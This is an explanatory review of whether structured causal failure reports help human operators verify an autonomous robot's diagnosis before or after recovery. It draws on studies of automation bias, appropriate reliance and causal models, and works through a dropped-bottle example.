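# Human oversight of autonomous robot recovery: do structured causal reports help people check the robot's diagnosis?

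## What an operator checks when a robot recovers from a failure

In autonomous recovery, a robot chooses and carries out an action by itself to resume a task after a failure. For example, a warehouse arm that drops a package might pick it up again with a firmer grip, or a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked might plan another route. To choose well, the robot needs a diagnosis, a statement of what caused the failure. A wrong diagnosis may lead to a repair that does nothing or makes matters worse. One safeguard is an operator, a person on site or at a remote desk who can approve, change or stop the recovery, or review it afterwards.

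The robot could give the operator a causal report, a record with fixed fields that links the failure to a stated cause. Few experiments directly test whether such a report helps the operator tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which people received correct explanations of a robot's failure, or took advice from an AI system on a task that involved no robot. How far each study applies here depends on what the participants saw and what the researchers measured.

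### From failure to recovery

A robot that recovers by itself detects that something went wrong, diagnoses the cause, chooses a recovery and carries it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation in general into four similar functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a robot can diagnose a failure without help and still wait for a person before it moves. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists several recovery options: replanning, retrying with a changed strategy, retreating to a safe position, switching to another skill and asking a person for help.

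*RoboBRIDGE* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects failures, diagnoses them and recovers without waiting for a person at any step. A fast checking model, for instance a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text), keeps comparing the current scene with what the plan expects. When it signals a failure with enough confidence, the system halts the robot and calls a diagnosis model, which infers the root cause and returns a recovery and a reason for it. The simplest recovery repeats the failed movement. More involved ones compute a new trajectory, make a new plan, or look at the whole scene afresh before planning. The published algorithm passes only the recovery to the next step, without the reason, which an operator would need to check the diagnosis.

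The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists ten levels of automation. Three adjacent levels fit robot recovery well, and they differ in how a person can intervene. At the lowest of the three, the system acts only if the user approves. At the next, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest, it acts first and informs the user afterwards, so the user can only audit whether the diagnosis and the recovery were sound. For riskier and more uncertain tasks, the standard recommends a level below all three, where the system only suggests a preferred action.

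An operator can also intervene by changing the recovery before or while it happens, for example by slowing the arm or picking another grip. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, people need to understand when to act and have enough control to do it. A two-second veto window with no view of the sensor readings gives the operator very little of either, and may still leave them with the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. They also distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. An audit is systemic oversight, so it comes too late to change the recovery under review but can improve later ones.

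An operator who presses "approve" agrees that a failure happened, that the diagnosis is right, that the recovery fits the diagnosis and that the movement is safe to make now. The diagnosis is the hardest of these to judge by looking at the robot.

### The dropped bottle

A robot arm lifts a plastic bottle from a table, and the bottle slides out of the gripper and falls. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failures of this kind with three hidden causes: they weakened the grip, made the object heavier, or made its surface more slippery. A little mechanics shows why the cause matters. Leaving aside the acceleration of the lift, a two-finger gripper holds the bottle as long as

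2μN ≥ mg

where N is the force with which each finger squeezes, μ the friction coefficient between finger and bottle, and mg the bottle's weight. Each cause spoils a different term.

Suppose the arm expects a dry bottle of half a kilogram, which weighs about 5 newtons, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. A squeeze of a little over 6 newtons will hold it, and the plastic buckles at 20 newtons. If the grip failed because the squeeze was too weak, the robot should squeeze harder and try again. But if the bottle weighs 2 kilograms, or if it is wet and the friction coefficient drops to 0.1, the fingers would need 25 newtons and would crush the bottle first. The heavy bottle needs a different lift, perhaps with support from below, and the wet one needs a wipe or a hold under the ring at its neck. All three failures look much the same to a bystander. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the force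 sensors separated the causes far better than the camera did.

Pathak and Krishna gave each cause one scripted repair. They assumed that a right repair takes one retry and a wrong one takes ten more, because the robot has to carry out the wrong repair, undo it and start over. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, instead measured how far the repair depends on the diagnosis, in a simulated task where one robot hand turns a key while the other pushes a door. Correcting the timing repaired 127 of 133 failures in which one hand was late. Pushing harder repaired 81 of 134 failures caused by too little force. In another 119 attempts with both faults, correcting the timing alone repaired 3, pushing harder alone repaired none, and doing both repaired 81.

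Their results also suggest that a successful recovery does not prove the diagnosis was right. One policy checked only whether the hands had overlapped in time, tried the matching correction and, if that failed, applied both corrections. It repaired 297 of 386 failures within two attempts. A policy that was given the true cause did no better over two attempts, though it repaired more on the first (289 against 200). A rough diagnosis may be good enough when a second attempt is easy, but probably not when it involves a broken bottle.

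### What a causal report contains

Here is a short causal report on the dropped bottle, with invented readings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | The bottle slid out of the gripper one second into the lift and fell to the table. |
| Stated cause | The grip was too weak. |
| Evidence | Grip force fell from 12 to 5 newtons during the lift. The slip began at about 6 newtons. |
| Alternatives | Heavy bottle: rejected, because the wrist sensor showed a load of 5 newtons, as expected. Slippery surface: rejected, because the bottle held at 12 newtons and a wet one would have slid at once. |
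| Confidence | 85% |
| Planned recovery | Grip again at 12 newtons, confirm that the force holds steady, repeat the same lift. |

The operator can compare the report's observation with what she saw. The evidence and the rejected alternatives contain claims she can test, for example by weighing the bottle or running a finger along it. That would be verification, which means comparing a diagnosis with evidence that does not depend on it. Reading the evidence field and finding it plausible is a weaker test, because the software that wrote a wrong diagnosis may also have written the evidence for it. She can also check whether the planned recovery follows from the diagnosed cause.

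An error code such as "grasp lost" reports the failure but not its cause. Some codes hint at a cause, but in terms only a specialist can use. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) gives the example "localization mismatch with odometry", which means roughly that two of the robot's estimates of its own position disagree.

An action recommendation is advice on what to do next. *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, by Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, studied operators like those who might work in a remote call centre for robots. It distinguished the question "What's wrong?", answered by "The robot has collided", from "How do I fix it?", answered by "Move the robot back". For the bottle, the recommendation would be "grip harder and retry". An operator can follow that advice without learning whether the robot ruled out a wet surface or never considered one.

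A free-text story can carry as much information as a causal report, and it often reads better. The fullest explanations that Das and colleagues wrote for their participants gave the last successful action, the failed action and the reason for the failure, for example that the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object because it was hidden from view. But a story has no fixed place for each item, so few readers will notice if it leaves out a second possible cause. An empty "alternatives" field in a causal report is hard to overlook. This argument is based only on the report's design, and experiments are needed to show whether operators look at the field.

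### Why average success can mislead

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure this case by case in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A robot's diagnosis can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible results.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
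|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Appropriate reliance |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an operator must accept correct diagnoses as well as reject wrong ones. An operator who rejects every diagnosis catches every error but is no use, because the correct diagnoses are rejected too. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding form of oversight, harder than taking over when a system gives up or spotting errors, because the overseer must also leave good outputs alone.

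If 90 of 100 causal reports give the right diagnosis, an operator who accepts them all judges 90% of them correctly but catches none of the 10 errors. A second operator checks each report but is a little too suspicious.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 88% |
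| Cost, in retries | 200 | 174 |

An operator who accepts every report without checking does better on the average alone, but worse in the bottom row, which measures effort in retries. It uses Pathak and Krishna's values: 1 for a right repair, 11 for a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 for a person's attention, which each rejection adds to the repair. The ten errors account for 110 of the 200 retries under blind acceptance. Checking saves only 26 retries over 100 reports, so the saving disappears if reading and testing a report takes more effort than about a quarter of a retry. The calculation also assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right one, but with three possible causes, knowing that the grip was fine still leaves two.

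Two rates describe the operators better than one average does. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes them from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice that the person accepts. An operator who accepts all advice scores 100% on both, while the checking operator has a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The study computes both rates only over cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because otherwise acceptance may just mean that the two agreed. This method requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). An operator who opens a finished causal report, however, may not have formed her own view first.

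Average reliance scores can improve even when people don't catch more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who received AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance easily explains.

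### Four outcomes that studies measure

Experiments on explanations for robot failures measure at least four different things, and a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on another.

Understanding the cause and choosing the right recovery are the easiest to confuse. An operator may know that the bottle is wet without realizing that the gripper can hold it by the neck, or may pick the neck hold from a list of recommendations without asking why it would work. Das and colleagues showed participants a simulated kitchen robot that had failed, asked them to identify the cause and the solution, and scored the two separately. Banerjee and colleagues had 200 people guide a robot's recovery through prerecorded videos, with 17 actions to choose from. They recorded how often participants picked a correct diagnosis, how often they picked the best action, and whether they completed the task within 20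 actions.

Catching a wrong diagnosis is a separate skill, and an experiment can measure it only if some of the diagnoses are wrong. Every explanation in the first experiment by Das and colleagues was true, so it can show that good explanations inform people but not that people would notice a wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues included false suggestions, but their compliance measure counts how often people followed any suggestion, true or false. A high figure could therefore come from people who judged the suggestions well or from people who followed them without judging.

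The remaining outcome is whether operators like or trust the robot, which is usually the easiest to measure. Banerjee and colleagues used a standard usability questionnaire. Such ratings may be a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425, about 18% of the variance). People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. Operators may therefore rate a causal report highly when they have read and believed it but not tested it.

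Researchers disagree about how a causal report affects an operator's ability to catch errors. Some think it helps operators check the diagnosis, because it gives the cause and the grounds for it in a form they can compare with the robot and the bottle. Others think a ready diagnosis discourages checking, because people let it replace their own search for evidence, which is called automation bias. A third group thinks operators need evidence they can test for themselves, and that a stated cause helps only as far as it leads them to that evidence.

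## The view that a causal report lets people check a recovery

Suppose the bottle has fallen and the operator's screen shows only "retrying with more force". She may suspect that more force is the wrong response, but she has to think of possible causes herself before she can check any. If a causal report gives "the grip was too weak" as the cause, she can look for something that contradicts it, such as a wet patch on the table. Checking a proposed cause usually takes less time than working one out.

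The stated cause also lets her judge the plan before the arm moves. If a report says "the bottle is wet" and proposes "squeeze harder", she can spot the mistake from a remote desk, because squeezing harder would crush the bottle. And if she intervenes, she knows what to change. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, similarly argues that failures in long tasks are rarely interchangeable, so choosing an intervention requires a diagnosis.

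*LEAF* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had to sort red and blue cubes into two boxes, one of which had a nearly invisible lid. The agent made its usual movements over both boxes and reported the task complete. When it simply retried, it stalled because it did not question whether the box was open. When it started over with information about the cause, it handled the box differently. This case only partly supports the view that a causal report lets people check a recovery, because the information was correct and was used by an AI agent rather than a person.

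Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026), in *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, claim that their causal reports support "operator oversight, audit, and safety accountability". How much an operator can rely on such a report depends on how the software determined the cause.

### Searching for the nearest success

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, presented a method in which people can inspect every step. Their robot had to stack one 5 cm cube on another. The designer first lists the variables that might matter, which in this case were the sideways offset in two directions, the drop height, the cubes' colours, and whether the upper cube stayed on. The researchers then simulated 20,000 drops with random positions, heights and colours.

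Choosing the drop height at random justifies the word "causal", because no hidden factor can then influence both the height and the outcome. So if higher drops fail more often, the height causes the extra failures, at least in the simulator.

A learning algorithm turns these drops into a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. The algorithm divides the continuous variables into intervals and uses statistical tests to find which variables depend on which. For the cubes, arrows ran from both offsets and the drop height to the outcome, but not from the colours. The outcome's table gives the chance that the cube stays on for each combination of offsets and height.

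After a real failure, the software looks up the combination that failed, then tests the combinations one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it finds one whose predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold (0.8 in the published examples). It uses this to give a contrastive explanation, which compares the failed situation with a similar one that would have been predicted to succeed. For instance, a cube dropped from a height of 8 cm and 2 cm off centre had a predicted chance of success of 0. The search stopped at a lower, more central drop with a predicted chance of 0.85, so the explanation was that the cube was "too high and too far to the front".

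The same method works on the dropped bottle. The probabilities below are illustrative, though they roughly follow the mechanics of the grip.

| Squeeze per finger | Dry, 0.5 kg | Wet, 0.5 kg | Dry, 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 newtons | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 newtons | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 18 newtons | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If a dry half-kilogram bottle fell when gripped at 5 newtons, raising the grip to 12 newtons is enough, giving 0.95, so the grip was too weak. If a wet bottle of the same weight fell at 12 newtons, squeezing harder gives only 0.10 while a dry surface gives 0.95, so the surface was too slippery. If the wet bottle fell at 5 newtons, neither change is enough alone (0.03 for the firmer grip, 0.10 for the dry surface), so the explanation has to include both. An operator with this table could quickly reject "squeeze harder" for a wet bottle. The best argument for basing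 the report on a causal model is probably that the operator can look up what would happen under a different setting and compare it with the plan.

However, there may be more than one near success. In another published example, a cube dropped from 5 cm and 1.5 cm off centre would probably have stayed on if it had been dropped from lower or closer to the centre. The explanation was only that the cube was too high, because the search happened to reach that change first. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that a failure often has several correct explanations. The model also estimated that the failed drop had a 58% chance of success, so the failure may have been partly bad luck. Lowering the cube is still good advice, because it raises the estimated chance to 91%.

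The method requires fairly little human labour. It uses only a success or failure label for each simulated attempt, whereas an earlier system by Das and colleagues learned six failure causes from 2,100 time steps already labelled with the cause.

### Causes several actions back

A badly placed cube may stay put until the third cube goes on top, so an operator who watches the tower fall will naturally suspect the last placement. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, dealt with this by putting all three placements into one network trained on 800,000 simulated towers.

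In one example, a real robot stacked a tower of cubes with the first cube 2 cm off centre. The tower fell after the second cube in one run and after the third in two others. The explanation was that the first cube was too far to the right, and the tower stood in all three runs with a corrected position. An operator could hardly have worked out the cause by watching the tower fall.

The other example is harder to interpret. Each cube sat 1 cm off centre from the one below, in the same direction. No single placement looked wrong, but the tower fell in all three runs. As before, the explanation named the first cube, and moving that cube fixed the tower in all three runs. But the second and third cubes were just as far off, and the operator might reasonably ask why the report leaves them out. The successful correction does not show that the first cube was the only cause.

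The larger network needed 20 times as much data as a single-cube network and prevented slightly fewer failures (75% against 78%). It also predicted failure for about nine in ten of the towers that would have stood. In the test data, 81% of all towers fell, as did 82% of those the network predicted would fall, so its warnings carried almost no information. The network's advantage is that it can trace a failure to an earlier action.

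### What "do" means, and what the circuit measures

Vasantakumaar and colleagues' software uses an idea from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl writes do(x = v) to mean that someone forces x to be v, whatever would normally have determined it, which is different from observing that x is v.

Suppose half the bottles are full and half are nearly empty, and the robot squeezes hard on 90% of the full ones but only 10% of the empty ones. A hard squeeze holds 50% of full bottles and 95% of empty ones, while a soft squeeze holds 10% and 80%. In the robot's records, hard squeezes succeed 54.5% of the time and soft ones 73%, so squeezing hard looks harmful. But the hard squeezes mostly went to full bottles. To find the effect of forcing a hard squeeze, one averages over all bottles in their true proportions:

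P(success | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5%

The same sum for a soft squeeze gives 45%, so squeezing hard does help. An operator who relied on the raw records would have chosen the wrong repair.

Vasantakumaar and colleagues apply this idea before the robot moves. In their experiment, a simulated robot carried a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. A planner proposed where the robot should stand and which arm it should use at each step. A tester then accepted or rejected the plan, so a "failure" in their reports is a rejected plan. The planner draws on a probability model of 1,742 successful runs, which the researchers reorganised into a "causal circuit" to compute the effects of do(x) quickly and exactly.

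For each rejected plan, the system produces a Failure Diagnosis Result, which lists the primary cause variable with its observed value and probability, a recommended range with its probability, and a profile of all the variables. For the bottle, it might list a squeeze of 5 newtons as the primary cause and recommend 10 to 14 newtons. If all the values lie outside anything seen in the successful runs, the system reports that separately and recommends no correction.

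The paper describes two ways of choosing the primary cause, and neither quite shows that the chosen variable caused the rejection. One computes, for each variable, the chance of success if the robot forced that variable to its value in the rejected plan and kept the others as they were. The variable with the lowest chance is the primary cause. But the plan is the same whichever variable is forced, so all the variables should get the same score unless some hidden factor interferes. A more useful score would measure how much the chance of success rises when only that variable changes.

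The other method scores each variable by how much probability lies close to its observed value, and picks the lowest score. The paper calls this probability interventional. Its construction divides the range of a variable x into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and gives each region a branch. If one ignores the outcome and adds up the branches, the result is

Σₖ P(x in Rₖ) × p(x | x in Rₖ) = p(x)

This is just how often the successful runs used that value, so the score measures how unusual the value is and no longer involves the intervention that "do" denotes.

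An unusual value is a good reason to look more closely. If no successful run approached the counter from a certain spot, there may be a wall in the way. But suppose the robot lifted the bottle with its left arm, which it used in 3% of successful lifts, and with a squeeze of 5 newtons, which it used in 8%. The report would list the left arm as the primary cause because it was the rarer value, although switching arms would not fix a weak grip. Variables with a wide spread can also get low scores even when their values are fine. If successful runs are spread evenly over 50 narrow positions, every position scores only 2%.

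One can test a suspected cause by changing only that variable and running the attempt again. Bonin and colleagues came close to this when they replayed every blocked attempt in the same simulated world under each correction. But the causal circuit's correction draws new values for the other variables as well as moving the primary cause into the recommended range, so any of these changes could explain a success.

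The system did well at finding working plans. With a deliberately degraded planner, it cut failed attempts over 5,000 rounds from 4,280 to 2,674, and average attempts per recovery from 2.86 to 1.13, compared with drawing new plans blindly. A good planner left less room for improvement, and failed attempts fell from 97 to 87. A simple rule that moved the most unusual value to the most common range might have done as well, without any claim about causes.

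### Records that a language model fills in

Two other systems from 2026 produce structured failure records without a causal model. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE-Policy, in which a language model plans the task and separate AI agents handle perception, monitoring and verification. When an agent detects a failure, it returns the observed evidence, the type of failure, the relevant changes in the scene and a likely cause "when one can be inferred". The planner then writes a diagnosis in ordinary text and adds a recovery step. If recovery fails about twice in a row, the planner revises the whole plan.

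The agent can leave the cause out, which is good because an operator may be better off with no diagnosis than with a guess. The monitor can also contradict the robot's status messages, for instance when a recovery command reports success but the arm still blocks the camera's view of a button. It is unclear how much the diagnoses help. Removing the monitoring and verification agents lowered average success on a simulated benchmark from 93.9% to 91.2%, but this removed a way of detecting failures as well as the diagnoses.

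Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, use failure records to decide what a robot should practise. A vision-language model looks at numbered frames from two cameras, one on the wrist and one to the side. It then fills in a record with these fields:

- the first frame that shows something wrong, and the stretch of video around it
- the object, the operation that failed (such as grasping or placing) and the type of failure
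- one to three factors that may have contributed, such as pose, friction or lighting
- the sequence of events, and written evidence that cites frame numbers
- a confidence score between 0.10 and 0.95

The model generates its own confidence score, which the researchers note is not a calibrated probability. They define the "earliest causal failure" as the first visible anomaly that can explain the eventual failure. For the bottle, this might be the frame in which it starts to slide. The frame number would help an operator jump straight to that moment in the video. But the slide also needs explaining, and any of the three causes can produce it. If the model lists "friction" as a factor, it has inferred this from the pictures.

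Yu and colleagues check the diagnosis by rebuilding the scene in simulation with the diagnosed conditions and running the original robot policy in it. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the system rejects the diagnosis and tries again. After three rejections, it trains on a broad range of conditions instead. The check is a good idea because the diagnosis has to make a prediction that can be tested. But the threshold looks too lenient. On real robots, the original policy succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time under ordinary conditions, depending on the task. If it does no better in simulation, a diagnosis that describes ordinary conditions could pass. The diagnoses were still useful for training, since practice around the diagnosed conditions raised success in unfamiliar situations to 90%, compared with 77.5% for practice over a broad range.

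All these systems can produce the sentence "the bottle fell because the grip was too weak", but they mean different things by "because".

| System | Source of the stated cause | What "causal" means |
|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro | A network learned from randomised simulations | Changing the variable changes the predicted outcome |
| Vasantakumaar and colleagues | A probability model of successful runs | In the more detailed method, the value is unusual among successful runs |
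| Fang and colleagues | AI agents reading sensor data and images | An agent judged this cause likely |
| Yu and colleagues | A vision-language model reading camera frames | The anomaly is the earliest visible one that could explain the failure |

A causal model makes predictions beyond its diagnosis, and people can test them. For example, if it attributes a failure to a grip that was too weak at 5 newtons, it also gives a chance of success at 12. A language model can make the same kind of prediction, but nothing ensures that the prediction agrees with its diagnosis. That diagnosis may still be right, and it can include causes that no designer listed. But an operator cannot tell from the diagnosis alone which kind of system produced it.

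Labeling the source of each statement in a report would help people check it. The execution log in *Skeptic* (2026) marks every entry as a robot reading, a depth-camera observation or an inference. For example, an entry may record that 20% of the pixels where an object stood now show a surface farther away. Together with the robot's readings, this supports the inference that the gripper closed on nothing. An AI agent uses the log to revise the robot's program, but the same labels could show an operator which entries are measurements.

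### What the operator has to take for granted

A causal report of any kind can give the true cause only if the software can represent that cause. Suppose the bottle is wet, the robot squeezes at 12 newtons, and no sensor detects the water. The software uses the illustrative table's entry for a dry bottle, which gives a 95% chance of success. The search by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, as published, tests the neighbours of the failed setting but not that setting. It would find a 90% chance of success at 18 newtons with a dry bottle and report that the grip was too weak. Because the bottle is wet, the true chance at 18 newtons is 10%.

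A causal report could easily guard against this by including the predicted success of the failed setting, as the published examples do. An operator who saw a prediction of 95% and a bottle on the floor would have reason to suspect that the model may be missing something.

Some failures also have more than one cause, and a format that allows only one cannot describe them properly. In the key-and-door task of Bonin and colleagues, a system that named one cause repaired 211 of the 386 failures within two attempts, while the policy that could fall back on both corrections repaired 297.

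A model learned in simulation also has to match the real world. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared their predictions with 180 real drops on each of two robots, and the success rates agreed to 71% on one and 69% on the other. They did not score the explanations, so these figures do not measure how often the explanations were right. The match was worst for higher drops, where the real cubes began to fall sooner than the simulated ones. In two of the published examples, the method recommends a drop from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, around the height where real success had already begun to decline. The method also assumes that the arrows in the network are correct. In a second task, dropping a ball into containers, the algorithm found four links but could not determine their directions, so the researchers set them by hand.

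Finally, the operator has to understand the fields, and none of these papers tested whether operators do. Vasantakumaar and colleagues call their reports interpretable because the variables have meaningful names, and Fang and colleagues call their system auditable because it records its decisions. Yu and colleagues compared their system's diagnoses with human labels, which tests accuracy, but the person present during the robot's runs was there for emergencies and did not diagnose failures. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro left automatically translating their results into sentences for future work. Some studies have tested failure explanations with users, but in the one by Das and colleagues, the explanations were written by hand.

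Operators may misread a report even when its names are meaningful. Suppose a Failure Diagnosis Result recommends a squeeze of 10 to 14 newtons with a probability of 0.6. Many operators would take this as a 60% chance that the next lift will succeed, but as the paper constructs it, the probability means that 60% of the successful runs used a squeeze in that range.

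## The view that a ready diagnosis makes people check less

An operator who understands every field of a causal report may still stop reading them. Suppose she has watched the arm recover from 200 dropped bottles. The first few times, she compared the diagnosis with the camera picture, ran a finger along the bottle and looked up the wrist sensor. The diagnosis was right every time. By the fiftieth bottle, she has good reason to think the checks take a minute and change nothing, so she glances at the stated cause and presses "approve". Researchers who hold this view attribute her behavior to experience, not laziness. Her conclusion is reasonable while the diagnoses stay right, but she could miss the error if a bottle slips because it is wet and the robot reports another cause.

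A detailed report could make people check even less. An operator who sees only "retrying with more force" knows that she has no explanation. But if the report lists two other causes, each marked "rejected" with a reason, it looks as if someone has already done the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate. A detailed evidence field might have the same effect.

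### Omission and commission errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in the 1990s. They argued that people like to save mental effort, and that following an automated cue is easier than gathering and weighing the evidence. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

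If the gripper cracks a bottle without dropping it, the robot may report no failure, and an operator who relies on its alerts won't check the bottle, which is an omission error. An operator who approves the robot's proposal to "grip harder" when the bottle is wet makes a commission error. Causal reports mainly risk commission errors, but they can also lead to something like an omission error. If a report omits wet surfaces as a possible cause, the operator may not think of them.

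Skitka measured both errors in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor did not announce six of the events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the monitor recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the monitor could be wrong. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

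The group with the monitor did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the group without it, because the monitor was usually right. The students guessed that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when 94% were. Warning operators that a robot's diagnoses are sometimes wrong may therefore not be enough, since these students expected more errors than there were and still followed most of the wrong recommendations.

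The monitor announced events but did not explain their causes, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about causal reports. It also does not show whether the students ignored the gauges or looked at them but trusted the monitor more.

### Attention and repeated success

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency, which means monitoring an automated process too little, overlaps with automation bias, and that attention is central to both. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as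 well as individuals. If they are right, telling an operator who supervises six robots to "always check the diagnosis" will probably achieve little.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe three ways a commission error can happen. The person may not look at the other evidence, may look but decide to trust the aid anyway, or may look without taking in what the evidence means. In earlier experiments with an automated fault-recovery aid, most of the errors came from not looking. A clearer evidence field in a causal report can help only operators who look at the evidence but misjudge it.

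Manzey and colleagues expected trust and automation bias to develop through a feedback loop. When a diagnosis turns out to be right, the operator trusts the next one more and checks it less. She then finds fewer errors, so the robot's record looks even better to her. The loop could be especially strong in robot recovery, because a recovery can succeed after a wrong diagnosis, as in the key-and-door task of Bonin and colleagues. An operator who judges diagnoses by whether the robot recovered will count some wrong ones as right. An obvious failure has the opposite effect on trust, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect than good experience.

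Checking less can also be sensible. In the earlier example, the operator who checked saved 26 retries over 100 reports, 10 of which were wrong. The table keeps the other numbers from that example but applies them to robots that make fewer errors.

| Wrong diagnoses per 100 | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of checking | Saved by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 174 | 26 |
| 5 | 150 | 154 | −4 |
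| 2 | 120 | 142 | −22 |

If fewer than about 6 in 100 reports are wrong, this operator makes matters worse by checking, even if checking takes no effort, because she rejects too many correct diagnoses. This changes if a wrong repair can injure someone, which is far worse than ten retries, or if the robot moves to a site where bottles are often wet. An operator who has stopped checking may be slow to notice that the error rate has risen.

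Knowing the average accuracy of the robot's diagnoses doesn't help an operator decide which reports to check. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter make this point about aviation, where operators often know only a system's overall reliability and so struggle to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

### Degrees of automation and the pilots in icing

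A machine has a higher degree of automation when it performs more of the four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or takes over more of any one of them. A robot that reports only "grasp lost" has a low degree. Adding a diagnosis raises it, adding a planned recovery raises it further, and carrying out the plan unless someone vetoes it raises it again. Researchers generally expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload. Many also expect it to leave people less aware of the situation and less practised when the automation fails. On this view, a wrong report should do more harm if it also recommends an action.

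Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can cause a stall. The right responses are nearly opposite, because a pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls. As with the dropped bottle, acting on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

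The 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was but not how to respond. The other nine had a command display, which recommended a response and, according to Manzey and colleagues, also gave the icing condition. The information was right 70% of the time. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that comes with icing, so the pilots had their own evidence to compare with the display.

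Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly erred by following the aid even though it contradicted what they could feel.

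These stall rates, which don't separate the two displays, suggest how accurate such an aid has to be. At 70% accuracy, the expected rate is

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

which is worse than having no aid. The aid breaks even at an accuracy of about 83%. But this assumes that pilots would treat a more accurate aid in the same way. If they trusted it more and checked it less, its remaining errors would do more damage, and the break-even point would be higher.

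The status display result is more troubling for causal reports, because a wrong diagnosis did harm even when the pilots had to choose the response themselves. Removing the "planned recovery" field would therefore probably reduce the risk but not eliminate it. However, each group had only nine pilots, and they had to act quickly while flying, whereas an operator looking at a stopped robot usually has more time. The displays also didn't include evidence or rejected alternatives, so the study can't show whether those fields would have helped.

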